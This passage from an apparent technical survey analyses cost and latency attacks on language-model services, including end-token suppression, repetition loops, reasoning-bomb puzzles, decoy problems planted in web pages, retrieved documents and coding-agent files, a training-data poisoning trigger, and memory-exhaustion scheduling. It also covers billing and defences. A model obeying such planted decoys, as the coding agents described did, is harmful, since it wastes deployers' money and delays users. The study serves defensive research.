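Reasoning models must also decide when to end their intermediate steps and begin the answer. Stopping early on easy questions saves a lot of computation. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, eight of them reasoning models, and found that they used an average of 1,158 tokens on a simple factual question and 11,926 on a competition mathematics problem.

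### Two ways to raise the cost of an answer

Jones and colleagues noted that an attack that lengthens answers may multiply the effect of one that increases the energy or compute used per token, such as an attack that causes rejected drafts. If one prompt tripled the number of tokens and made each use 1.5 times as much energy, the answer would use 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times as much.

The 4.5 figure is a prediction. ADSD's result on code comes closest to measuring the combined effect, because decoding slowed down and the answers apparently got longer. But the estimate of how much longer they got assumes that the two effects multiply, so it can't confirm that they do.

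The two effects may also interact. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, note that compute cost grows faster than output length. Chung and colleagues' energy figures for ordinary use imply that each token of a reasoning response took about 2.5 times as much energy as a token of casual conversation. An attack that lengthens the output could therefore also raise the energy used per token, without a separate attack to do so.

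An attack that makes the model repeat itself would probably reduce the time per token if the host uses speculative decoding, since repetition is easy to draft. In the earlier example with five drafted tokens, speculation made decoding 2.95 times as fast, and perfect guesses would make it 4.8 times as fast. With perfect guesses, ten times as many tokens would take only about six times as long.

Token counts can also overstate how much an attack raises latency and energy use. Gu and colleagues describe DrainCode, an attack on programming assistants that made output 3 to 10 times as long but raised latency by only 85 percent and energy use by 49 percent.

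### Suppressing the end token

Dong and colleagues attacked 13 open models with between 125 million and 30 billion weights. Their method, Engorgio, optimises a whole imaginary text, made up of the prompt and the long answer that should follow it. For each position it keeps a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, which gradients can adjust smoothly, and it minimises

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*<sub>*i*</sub>(end) + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *E*<sub>*i*</sub>

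where *P*<sub>*i*</sub>(end) is the probability of the end token at position *i*, *E*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's error in predicting the next token of the imaginary text, and *λ* balances the two. The first sum covers every position because the attacker can't know where the model will try to stop. The second keeps the imaginary answer close to something the model would really write after that prompt. The attacker sends only the first 32 tokens and leaves the model to write the rest.

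Building one attack prompt for a 7-billion-weight model takes just under three minutes on a data-centre chip, according to Gu and colleagues, and the attacker can reuse it. With almost no randomness in token choice, most of the models reached their output limit or came close to it. More randomness weakened the attack. Samantha, a chat model, averaged 944 tokens under attack with low randomness and 406 with higher randomness, compared with 232 on ordinary prompts.

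Attackers who can alter the model don't need a special prompt. Gu and colleagues report that poisoning less than 1 percent of the training data made a model never produce the end token after a trigger, and that later safety training did not undo this. Another attack suppressed the end token for every user by flipping one to four bits in the stored weights.

### Trapping the model in a loop

In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Engorgio mostly failed on chat models. On an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, it raised the average answer length only from 353 to 396 tokens, with a limit of 4,096. They suspect the cause is the chat format, which marks where the user's text ends and the answer begins. Engorgio worked when they removed the format. This may not be the whole explanation, because Dong and colleagues designed Engorgio to account for the format.

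LoopLLM tries to start a repetition that sustains itself. Each time a model repeats a phrase, the next repetition becomes more probable, until almost nothing else can follow. Chat models tend to ignore repetition in the user's text, so the attack has to get it into the answer. It starts with a 30-token suffix that repeats a short segment of one or five tokens, then swaps tokens to minimise

−(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *P*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*<sub>*j*</sub>)

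where *N* is the length of the answer and *P*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*<sub>*j*</sub>) is the probability of the segment's *j*-th token at position *i*. This rewards the model for putting any part of the segment anywhere in its answer.

The one-token version brought most of the 12 open models close to their limits. Li and colleagues use a lenient standard, counting a prompt as successful if at least 3 of 16 runs reach the limit. The average lengths they report are close to what they would get if they counted every run of a successful prompt at full length, so either successful prompts reach the limit in nearly every run, or the averages overstate the length of a typical run.

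A rule that stops the model when it repeats one token too often cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3 from 93 to 14 percent. The rule barely affected the five-token version, which still succeeded on 76 percent of prompts. Prompts built using two Llama 3 models together also lengthened the answers of commercial models, raising the average from 341 to 927 tokens on DeepSeek-V3 and from 437 to 894 on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

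### Results that follow the output limit

If an attack always makes the model generate tokens up to the limit, its amplification factor in tokens is the limit divided by the length of an ordinary answer. The table compares this maximum with the measured factors.

| Attack | Model | Output limit | Ordinary length | Attacked length | Factor | Maximum factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engorgio | Samantha | 1,024 | 232 | 944 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
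| Engorgio | Samantha | 4,096 | 314 | 3,952 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| LoopLLM | Llama3-1B | 1,024 | 294 | 1,024 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| LoopLLM | Llama2-7B | 2,048 | 309 | 1,930 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| LoopLLM | Llama3-8B | 4,096 | 353 | 3,892 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| LoopLLM | Llama2-13B | 8,192 | 298 | 7,439 | 25.0 | 27.5 |

The upper end of Engorgio's headline range of 2 to 13 times comes from the Samantha test with the higher limit. Quadrupling the limit tripled the factor, with the same model and method. LoopLLM's factor of 25 is therefore weak evidence that it is a stronger attack than Engorgio. The factor mostly reflects the deployer's settings, so how often an attack reaches the limit is a better measure of the attack.

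Developers can be careless when setting these token limits. Gu and colleagues cite a count of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation.

The limit matters just as much for a whole server. Liu, Wang and colleagues simulated a server where a tenth of the requests were attacks and the rest were simple factual questions. The attacks took 27 percent of the computing time with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and 64 percent with a limit of about 32,000. Based on these shares, an attack request took about 3.4 times as long as an ordinary one at the lower limit and 16 times as long at the higher one.

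### Puzzles that invite long reasoning

ReasoningBomb targets the decision to stop reasoning. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for a long time. Training by trial and error requires a score for each puzzle. The obvious score is the length of the target model's response, but it takes longer to measure as the puzzles improve. In one test, the time rose from 23 to 191 seconds.

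Instead, they used a small network to predict how long an open model would reason about a puzzle, based on the model's internal state after reading it. The predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the real lengths on the training data and 0.56 on a different model. The puzzle writer was also rewarded for variety, because otherwise it produced nearly the same puzzle every time.

The forecast works because a model's state after reading a prompt already contains information about how long it will reason. An attacker can therefore target the model's early representation of the task. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) found a similar effect with text placed in a robot's surroundings. Text that made the task seem to need long reasoning reliably caused it, but arbitrary text did not. The first 32 tokens of the response were enough to rank the candidate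 texts.

With a budget of 256 tokens per puzzle, the attack produced an average of 18,759 tokens. The same puzzle writer reached 12,201 without any training, so asking a model for hard puzzles was enough to reach about two thirds of that total.

### Planting work in someone else's prompt

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) attacks applications that read web pages, documents or code. The attacker hides a decoy problem in a page that the application will insert into its prompt. When the user asks an ordinary question, the model solves the decoy in its hidden reasoning before it answers.

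The best decoy problems are long rather than difficult. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku, but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model keeps going when it can check many small steps and go back to correct them. Their main decoy is a planning exercise with a lot of arithmetic. An attacker can have a language model write variants of it and keep those that use the most tokens.

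The planted text also needs to give the model a harmless reason to solve the decoy. The model tended to ignore text that only told it to solve the problem and hide the result. Text that asked for a trivial change to the answer based on the decoy's result, such as one extra word, worked better.

The table shows reasoning tokens for OpenAI's o1, using one decoy text for every question.

| Task | Ordinary | Attacked | Added | Factor |
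|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a short passage (SQuAD) | 160 | 7,440 | 7,280 | 46 |
| Questions on web articles (FreshQA) | 570 | 7,150 | 6,580 | 13 |
| Finding an object in a story | 720 | 7,320 | 6,600 | 10 |
| Assigning people to tasks | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6,360 | 6 |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6,410 | 6 |

The decoy adds roughly the same number of tokens whatever the question, between 6,400 and 7,300. The often-quoted 46-fold increase comes from SQuAD, where the ratio is high because the questions need so little reasoning without the decoy. The number of added tokens is more useful to a host than the ratio.

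The models mostly kept their accuracy. On o1, accuracy rose on two of the tasks, fell slightly on two and stayed the same on SQuAD. Some other models lost more. Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80 to 66 percent on the murder mysteries, though that test had only 50 questions.

In a 2026 revision, Kumar and colleagues planted decoys in files that coding agents read. The worst case was OpenCode running the open model Kimi K2.6, whose reasoning rose from 722 to 9,175 tokens. The finished programs still passed all their tests. The paper describes Claude Code as more robust because its reasoning rose only 2.8-fold. However, its other output, which the deployer also pays for, rose from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens because agents sometimes wrote extra programs to solve the decoy. That increase was slightly larger than the one for OpenAI's Codex.

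### Getting a poisoned document retrieved

Many applications search a collection of documents and put the best matches into the prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. OverThink assumes that the planted text reaches the prompt. In *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by putting a fixed decoy, adapted from OverThink, into documents from three collections. The search returned the decoy for 3 percent of the questions in one collection, 42 percent in another and none in the third.

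Their own attack, CREEP, trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write a new document for each question. A document gets no reward if the search doesn't return it. Otherwise, its reward grows with the number of tokens the target uses, and is higher if the answer stays correct and shows no sign of tampering. One version of the attack contradicts facts in the other documents so that the target has to work out which is right, as *CODE* (2026) also does. Another lets the Llama model choose the method.

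The table gives results on 100 factual questions. The factor counts a question as 1 if the search missed the document, and "answers kept" is the share of correct answers when the search found it.

| Target | Contradictions: factor | Answers kept | Free choice: factor | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.12 | 75% | 7.55 | 94% |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.52 | 84% | 1.22 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.22 | 64% | 1.03 | 94% |
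| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.90 | 51% | 1.18 | 88% |

The abstract reports increases of up to 13.12 times without damage to the answers, but the documents used to get that figure damaged a quarter of GPT-5's answers and half of DeepSeek-R1's. The free-choice result on GPT-5 is better evidence, since the model used 7.55 times as many tokens and still nearly always gave the right answer. The free-choice version had little effect on the other three models.

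According to Liu, Ning and colleagues, GPT-5's result arises because the attack makes a model that usually answers briefly reason at length. This would fit the general rule that the more a method saves, the more of that saving an attack can undo. But in Kumar and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 used almost the same number of reasoning tokens on ordinary FreshQA questions (560 and 550), so a difference in their usual length may not explain the result.

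### Models that choose their own effort

Where customers can set a model's reasoning effort, a low setting only partly protects against attacks that lengthen reasoning. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, attacks raised o1's reasoning from 350 tokens on ordinary questions to 4,940 at low effort, and from 810 to 10,180 at high effort. An attacked request at low effort used about half as many tokens as one at high effort, but still about six times as many as an ordinary request at high effort.

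The same researchers compared generations of models up to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Under attack, Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens and Claude 3.7 used 1,710. They conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. But these are totals under attack, and a model that also reasons longer on ordinary questions could have a higher total without a higher amplification factor.

In their tests of OpenAI's models, GPT-5 used more tokens under attack than the older o3-mini on FreshQA (3,610 compared with 2,180) but fewer on SQuAD (2,940 compared with 4,900).

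None of these comparisons isolates the effect of letting the model choose its effort level. A direct test would run one model on the same set of attacked and ordinary questions, first at a fixed effort level and then with the model choosing. Kumar and colleagues warn that planted text might push a model that chooses its own level to a higher one, and they suggest estimating the effort needed from the user's own question, which the attacker can't edit.

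### When a question deserves long reasoning

Suppose a student sends a competition problem and an attacker sends a puzzle designed to waste computing time. If the model spends 15,000 tokens on each and gets both right, the token count doesn't distinguish them. Measured averages for real problems and attack puzzles can also be close. The table uses results from Liu, Wang and colleagues, with problems from the American mathematics competition AIME.

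| Model | Simple facts | AIME problems | ReasoningBomb | Attack compared with AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 | 1.9 |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 | 3.1 |
| Average of ten models | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 | 1.6 |

Filters did no better. A perplexity filter combined with a language model that judged both the prompt and the start of the response flagged 1.1 percent of the AIME problems and 1.6 percent of the attack puzzles.

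A more promising test is whether the model could have reached the same answer with less work. Repetition loops fail this test because everything after the answer is waste. OverThink also fails because, without the planted decoy, o1 answers a SQuAD question correctly with 160 reasoning tokens instead of 7,440. The extra work is wasted because the user never asked for it, not exactly because the model stopped too late, since the decoy does take thousands of tokens to solve. The student's problem passes if shorter reasoning would make a wrong answer more likely.

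The vandal's puzzle may also pass. If it takes 15,000 tokens to solve, the model stopped at the right time. The puzzle differs from a legitimate hard question only in that nobody wanted the answer, and the host can't see that. Gu and colleagues' definition of amplification excludes naturally hard questions, so it arguably excludes this puzzle too. Some of ReasoningBomb's puzzles may be impossible to solve, since its training examples included contradictory conditions. Liu, Wang and colleagues counted tokens but did not grade the answers, so it is unclear how much of the reasoning was necessary.

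An efficiency attack is therefore clearest when the attacker adds text to someone else's question, because the question without that text is a fair baseline. When the attacker writes the whole prompt, the attack can be indistinguishable from heavy use, so a host that wants to control its costs must set a token limit for all requests, including legitimate ones such as the student's.

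## Who pays for the extra computation

The host, the company that runs the machines, does not always pay for the extra machine time that an efficiency attack uses. Who pays depends on the host's contract with the deployer, the company that offers the application. It also depends on whether the attack adds tokens (for example, a puzzle that triggers long reasoning) or adds work behind each token (for example, a suffix that causes rejected drafts).

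### Four ways of paying

A deployer with its own hardware has already bought the chips, so extra computation first raises its electricity costs. Once the chips are fully used, the extra computation also takes machine time away from other requests.

A deployer that rents GPUs by the hour pays the same for a busy hour as for an idle one, so an attack adds nothing to the bill until the deployer needs more machines. Suppose a service runs on 100 rented machines that are busy 80 percent of the time, and an attack raises the average work per request by 16 percent. The deployer then needs 116 machines to keep utilization at 80 percent. If software rents extra machines automatically, the bill may rise before anyone notices the cause.

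A host that charges a deployer per token bills for the tokens read and written, so the host bears the cost of any extra computation per token. A user on a flat subscription pays the same every month, so the extra cost falls on the company that sells the subscription. That company may own its hardware, rent it or buy tokens from a host.

| Arrangement | Who pays for more work per token | Who pays for more tokens |
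|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own hardware | Deployer, in electricity and lost capacity | Deployer, in the same way |
| GPUs rented by the hour | Deployer, in lost capacity or extra machines | Deployer, in the same way |
| Payment per token | Host | Deployer, through the bill |
| Flat subscription | The seller or its host | The seller, though users may reach a usage limit sooner |

Routing does not fit the third row because sending a question to a more expensive model changes the price of every token. The strings that caused the commercial router Unify to choose a more expensive model raised the customer's bill by a factor of 1.7.

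Under per-token billing, a host with spare capacity earns more from an attack that lengthens answers, but it loses money on one that causes rejected drafts. It therefore has a stronger financial reason to watch its acceptance rates than to stop runaway answers.

### Do rejected drafts raise a per-token bill?

Wang and colleagues describe ADSD, their attack on speculative decoding, as a "denial-of-wallet" risk for applications that pay per token or have a fixed quota. A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the victim's bill instead of taking their service offline.

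The per-token part of this claim is mostly wrong, because rejected drafts never appear in the answer and customers don't pay for them under ordinary per-token billing. On school mathematics, ADSD lengthened the answers by only about 4 percent. A customer would have paid for that increase and the five tokens of the suffix, while the host supplied 62 percent more machine time.

On programming problems, the answers apparently grew by about 68 percent. The extra length, not the rejections, would have raised the customer's bill substantially.

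The host's loss can be large. On the mathematics test, each token took 56 percent more machine time. A host that used to spend 60 cents of every dollar it earned on computing would now spend 94 cents. This assumes the host serves one request at a time, as in the experiment, and the figure would be different for a busy server. A host that lost this much for long would probably raise its prices, and all its customers would then share the cost.

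Rejected drafts use up a quota of machine time but not a quota of tokens. A customer who has reserved a fixed share of a host's hardware is in much the same position as one who rents GPUs, and gets fewer tokens from that share during an attack.

Customers do pay for one kind of draft. With OpenAI's *Predicted Outputs*, the customer supplies a guess at the answer, such as the current version of a file the model is about to edit, and OpenAI charges the output price for any part of the guess that the answer doesn't use. A sample usage record in OpenAI's guide lists 39 output tokens, 10 of them from rejected guesses. Cerebras, another host, has the same billing rule, and its *Predicted Outputs* documentation recommends sending ordinary requests when many guesses fail. Microsoft's *Predicted outputs* warns that a large request with mostly rejected guesses can also take longer.

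Suppose a developer using OpenAI's Predicted Outputs sends a 2,000-token file as the prediction, and text planted in the file makes the model write 2,000 different tokens. The developer pays for 4,000 output tokens instead of 2,000. Exposure is narrow because OpenAI offers the feature only on its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Willison (2024) pointed out in *New OpenAI feature* that customers get no discount for correct predictions.

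### Hidden reasoning and repeated input

Customers pay for reasoning tokens. OpenAI counts them as output tokens in its usage records, and Cerebras does the same. The OverThink decoy added about 7,280 reasoning tokens to each of OpenAI o1's answers on short passages. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million output tokens, that would add about 7 cents per question, or about $7,280 over 100,000 questions.

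If the host hides the reasoning, the customer can't easily tell whether an attacker lengthened it or the host overcounted its tokens. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) examines the second possibility with an audit of token inflation by hosts.

The same input can also be billed more than once. An agent is a model that works in many steps and calls tools, such as a web search. It usually keeps each tool's result in its history and processes the whole history again at every later step. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) shows how an oversized result from an untrusted tool can raise the cost of the rest of the task. A 5,000-token result that stays in the history for 20 model calls adds 100,000 input tokens to the bill.

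A discount for cached input would reduce the cost of resending the same text. A host that keeps the KV cache for the unchanged start of a prompt doesn't have to compute that part again and may charge less for it. Suppose 20 calls begin with the same 5,000 tokens, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. The customer would pay full price for those tokens in the first call and a tenth of it in the other 19, which is the price of 14,500 ordinary input tokens. But caching requires the beginning of each request to be identical, so a change near the start can remove the discount from everything after it.

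*Persistent Billable State* describes reporting the problem to several companies and software projects, including the team that maintains the Python toolkit for MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. That team closed the report, saying that limiting what goes back into the model's context is the application's job. This leaves the task to the deployer, who also pays for the extra computation.

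The bill is a poor way to detect an attack. Microsoft's guidance on controlling agent costs notes that it arrives late, so a deployer has to stop overspending while the agent is still running. High spending can also have innocent causes. *Who Cares About LLM costs?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, mentions users who paste in long documents and software that keeps retrying after a malformed response.

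### How much hostile traffic a service can absorb

In the earlier example, the adaptive model averages 40 units of computation per ordinary request and uses at most 105, while the fixed model always uses 100. If a share *h* of requests is hostile and each hostile request reaches the maximum, the adaptive model's average is 40 + 65*h*. The table assumes that the total number of requests stays the same and that the host bought enough hardware for an average of 50 units.

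| Hostile share | Average cost | Load on hardware sized for 50 | Saving compared with the fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 80% | 60% |
| 10% | 46.5 | 93% | 53.5% |
| 15.4% | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 72.5 | 145% | 27.5% |
| 92.3% | 100 | 200% | 0% |
| 100% | 105 | 210% | 5% loss |

The hostile share at which the average reaches any level *K* is

(*K* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

where *c* is the ordinary cost and *a* the attacked cost. With *K* at 50, the host runs out of capacity at about 15 percent hostile traffic. With *K* at 100, the adaptive model stops being cheaper than the fixed one at about 92 percent. Between those two points, the host still does less computation per request than the fixed model would, but it can't keep up with demand.

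The danger therefore comes less from adopting the adaptive model than from cutting hardware to match its average load. A host running the fixed model with the same 25 percent headroom would own capacity for 125 units. If it kept that hardware and switched to the adaptive model, it could serve every request even if all were hostile, and it would still save electricity on ordinary traffic. To save on hardware as well, it has to decide how much hostile traffic to plan for. Planning for 30 percent, for example, requires capacity for 59.5 units plus the usual headroom.

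Users experience delays from the attack before the hardware is full. In the simplest queueing model, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait is *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) times the average service time, where *ρ* is the load. If 10 percent hostile traffic raises the average service time by 16 percent, a server at 80 percent load rises to 93 percent. The average wait then grows from 4 service times to about 13, and because each service time is also longer, the wait almost quadruples. Servers that handle many requests in parallel have shorter waits, but these also rise steeply near full load.

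An attacker might add requests instead of replacing ordinary ones. For every 100 ordinary requests, there are 1,000 units of spare capacity. It would take 25 more ordinary requests to use that up, but ten attack requests are enough to exceed it. If the attacker plants text in a popular document, ordinary users send the requests that need extra computation, so the attacker doesn't have to send any.

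In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues conclude that the amplification factor alone is not enough to predict whether an attack will cause a failure. The outcome also depends on spare capacity, existing limits, whether delays build up in a queue, and what the system does when a result is late.

### Filling the shared memory

In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ADSD, found that one customer's long answer often doesn't delay everyone else, even though large servers process many people's requests together. They ran Qwen3-8B in batches of 16 on one graphics card with the serving engine vLLM. When LoopLLM's repetition prompts made up 50 to 75 percent of the requests, other users waited only 3 to 5.7 percent longer for the first token of their answers, and later tokens came about 7 percent more slowly.

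Modern serving engines use *continuous batching*, in which a waiting request joins the batch as soon as any running request finishes. In a batch of 16, a long answer occupies one place while short requests keep passing through the other 15. This works only while there is enough memory for the KV caches of new requests, and all customers on a machine share that memory.

The group's attack, Fill and Squeeze, exhausts that memory:

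1. The attacker sends short requests and times the gaps between the tokens that come back. Every decoding step has to read the caches of all running requests, so the gaps grow as memory fills up.
2. If there is plenty of free memory, the attacker sends prompts that produce long answers. This is the "fill". By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so when the next request doesn't fit, everyone behind it has to wait too.
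3. Once memory is nearly full, the attacker switches to short requests that use few tokens. This is the "squeeze". Each one can force the software to remove a running request's cache, which it must later recompute or copy back.

The table gives the average wait for the first token, in seconds, for ordinary users. ExtendAttack is an earlier attack that triggers long reasoning. Fill and Squeeze can use either plain prompts or ExtendAttack prompts.

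| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

The headline range of 75 to 742 times comes from the plain prompts on Qwen and Gemma. At assumed prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, every Fill and Squeeze attack in the table cost less than a dollar. Under per-token billing, the host would collect that money, while its other customers would wait longer.

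Wang and colleagues' own results don't fully support their claim that earlier attacks are "largely ineffective" against modern servers. ExtendAttack, sent on a fixed schedule regardless of memory use, made users of the DeepSeek model wait more than 150 times as long as usual, a longer delay than Fill and Squeeze caused with plain prompts. Long answers seem to do little harm to other users until they fill the memory, and Fill and Squeeze fills it more reliably.

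The main tests used a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. When the researchers spread a model over more GPUs, the same attack caused shorter delays at four GPUs and no longer worked at eight. Slowing a large host would therefore take a larger attack. The attacker can save money by waiting for a busy hour, when ordinary users have already filled much of the memory. In a test based on real traffic records, this lowered the attacker's cost by 40 percent.

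Fill and Squeeze doesn't target an acceleration method, but attacks that do could fill memory in the same way. If rejected drafts make every request take three times as long, and requests keep arriving at the same rate, about three times as many will be in memory at once. A host that planned for the faster speed could run out of memory even though answers stayed the same length.

### An image cascade pushed past its capacity

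*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) traces how an attack on an adaptive system delays other users. The attack targets EdgeBoost, an image-classification cascade built by other researchers. A small model on a device answers in 1.3 milliseconds. If the probabilities of its top two answers differ by less than 0.72, the device sends the image to a larger model in the cloud, which takes 27.4 milliseconds.

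The attack changes each pixel by at most about 3 percent of its range to bring the top two probabilities closer together. In a test on 1,000 images, the share sent to the cloud rose from 46.3 to 99.9 percent, so the same number of requests created 2.16 times as much cloud work.

Attackers who saw only whether each image went to the cloud still reached 88.5 percent, with at most 31 tries per image. A single reusable pattern, tested on other images, raised the share sent to the cloud from about 46 to 79 percent. An attacker who can choose the image doesn't need to alter it, because nearly half of ordinary images already go to the cloud. An attacker who tries eight ordinary images at random has a more than 99 percent chance of finding one that goes to the cloud, and can then send that one.

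The altered images also made both models less accurate. The small model's accuracy fell from 73 to 29 percent. On the images that reached the cloud, the larger model was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 percent on the unaltered versions.

Gu and colleagues then simulated the queue for the cloud model, using processing times measured on a data-centre chip. The service received 50 requests per second, and the cloud server, working on one at a time, could handle 36.5 per second, or 73 percent of the total. Ordinary clients escalated 46 percent of their requests, which kept the server 63 percent busy. Attackers escalated all of theirs, so by the same formula for hostile traffic, the server is full when the hostile share reaches (0.73 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or 50 percent.

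At that point, the 99th-percentile latency for ordinary users' cloud requests (the time within which 99 percent of them finish) rose tenfold, from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, even though the attack only doubled the cloud work per hostile request. With 40 percent hostile traffic and the server 93 percent busy, this latency had already reached 834 milliseconds.

The tenfold figure applies only to a service that is already fairly busy. With the same share of hostile requests, the increase was 1.6-fold at 30 total requests per second and 2.7-fold at 40. The increase also ranged from 2.3- to 12.8-fold depending on how evenly the requests arrived. The simulation left out network delays, batching and the option of adding servers.

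### Who loses when the host limits escalations

The same researchers tested a defence called Bounded Escalation, which doesn't try to recognise altered images. It limits how many requests reach the cloud and which ones go first. A rejected request gets the small model's answer, which the device has already computed. The defence has three parts and an optional fourth:

- Each identity earns escalations at 0.69 per second and can save up to five.
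- Anonymous requests can enter the queue only while it is less than half full.
- Requests from authenticated users, who have proved their identity to the service, go first.
- Optionally, all anonymous users together share a limit of about 15 escalations per second.

The attacker in this test split 25 accounts into 250 identities so each identity stayed under its own limit. The table shows 99th-percentile latencies for requests the cloud accepted.

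| Defence | Authenticated users | All ordinary users | Legitimate anonymous escalations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit per identity only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for authenticated users only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with the shared limit | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Priority protects authenticated users almost completely, but it moves the delay to everyone else. Only the shared limit shortens the queue for both groups, and it does so by rejecting just over half of the legitimate anonymous requests. Legitimate anonymous users escalate about 6 requests per second and the attacker escalates 25, so about 31 requests compete for 15 places, and the limit rejects both kinds at the same rate.

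Rejected users get a fast answer that is more often wrong. The researchers estimate that accuracy across all ordinary users falls from 89.7 to 85.5 percent. Raising the shared limit to 32 per second cut rejections to about 3 percent but brought latency for ordinary users back up to about 1,550 milliseconds.

At 15 per second, a shared limit alone did nearly as well as the full Bounded Escalation scheme, with a latency of 94 milliseconds and the same rejection rate. The scheme's other protections matter when the host sets the limit too high. At 32 per second, authenticated users had a latency of 76 milliseconds under the full scheme and 1,623 milliseconds under the shared limit alone.

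The larger model's compute time is still limited, so the defence mainly determines which users go without it. A service with few anonymous users could accept this, but on a public service the shared limit would let an attacker deny many visitors the larger model. The same trade-off should apply to language-model cascades that share a busy large model, though GateDrain tested only images.

### OWASP's guidance and the record of incidents

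The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. The current edition, released in August (OWASP, 2026), has an entry on "unbounded consumption", which covers applications that allow excessive and uncontrolled use of a model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the possible consequences are service disruption, unsustainable costs and the copying of the model.

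The entry rose from tenth place to sixth. The security company Invicti, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), attributes the rise to a change of emphasis from denial of service to unequal costs. OWASP now warns that attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". According to Invicti, reasoning models, requests that include images or audio, and chains of tools all multiply the cost of a request. It also reports that OWASP no longer considers request limits sufficient, and recommends controls that count tokens, spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents.

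Counting tokens clearly improves the defense against attacks that lengthen answers or reasoning. It would miss attacks that increase the computation per token, such as those that cause rejected drafts, delayed exits or overloaded experts. To catch these, a host would also have to measure machine time per request.

The older entry, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, listed denial of wallet and "resource-intensive queries" among its examples but named no acceleration method. It cited the 2020 work on sponge examples and a security incident at the software firm Sourcegraph that involved manipulating usage limits.

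For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These incidents determine a quarter of the ranking and a vote among practitioners determines the rest, so sixth place doesn't mean that attacks on cost are the sixth most common kind. Neither Invicti's nor Infosecurity Magazine's account describes a real incident of an attack on an acceleration method. The evidence for those attacks comes from experiments, a few of them on commercial services, such as the 2020 test of Microsoft's translator and the later tests of routers and mixture-of-experts models.

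Such an attack is also unlikely to appear in vulnerability databases, which mostly record flaws in particular pieces of software. A company with an inflated bill may just pay it or ask for a refund, and a host whose drafts are rejected more often than usual may blame a change in its traffic. Unless hosts record acceptance rates, exit layers and escalations for each customer, they might not recognise a small attack of this kind.

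## Whether cheaper models must be less robust

Researchers often describe a trade-off between efficiency and robustness, but the phrase covers three separate claims:

- A lower average cost widens the gap to the cost ceiling.
- Efficient models are easier to push into wrong answers.
- Defences use up the saving.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a model with 4-bit weights may be easier to prompt into giving an unsafe answer, but no prompt can make it go back to 16-bit weights.

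### The gap between average and maximum cost

A method that keeps the full model in reserve lowers average compute but leaves the maximum unchanged, so the gap between them widens.

Fixed acceleration lowers average computation and its ceiling together. For example, if quantization halved the computation for every input to the adaptive model, the average would fall from 40 units to 20 and the ceiling from 105 to 52.5. The largest possible amplification factor would still be 2.6, but an attacker who reached the ceiling would use half as much computation as before. A host that compared methods only by their amplification factors would miss this improvement.

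Design also affects how much of the gap an attacker can use. Jones and colleagues built Speedbump-P suffixes for seven methods of speculative decoding. The table gives their results for Vicuna-13B summarising news articles, as speeds relative to plain decoding.

| Drafting method | Greedy, ordinary | Greedy, attacked | Sampling, ordinary | Sampling, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE-3 | 3.40 | 1.42 | 2.78 | 0.96 |
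| EAGLE-2 | 2.42 | 1.76 | 2.15 | 1.36 |
| EAGLE | 2.13 | 1.40 | 1.89 | 1.08 |
| Copying from the prompt | 1.97 | 1.12 | – | – |
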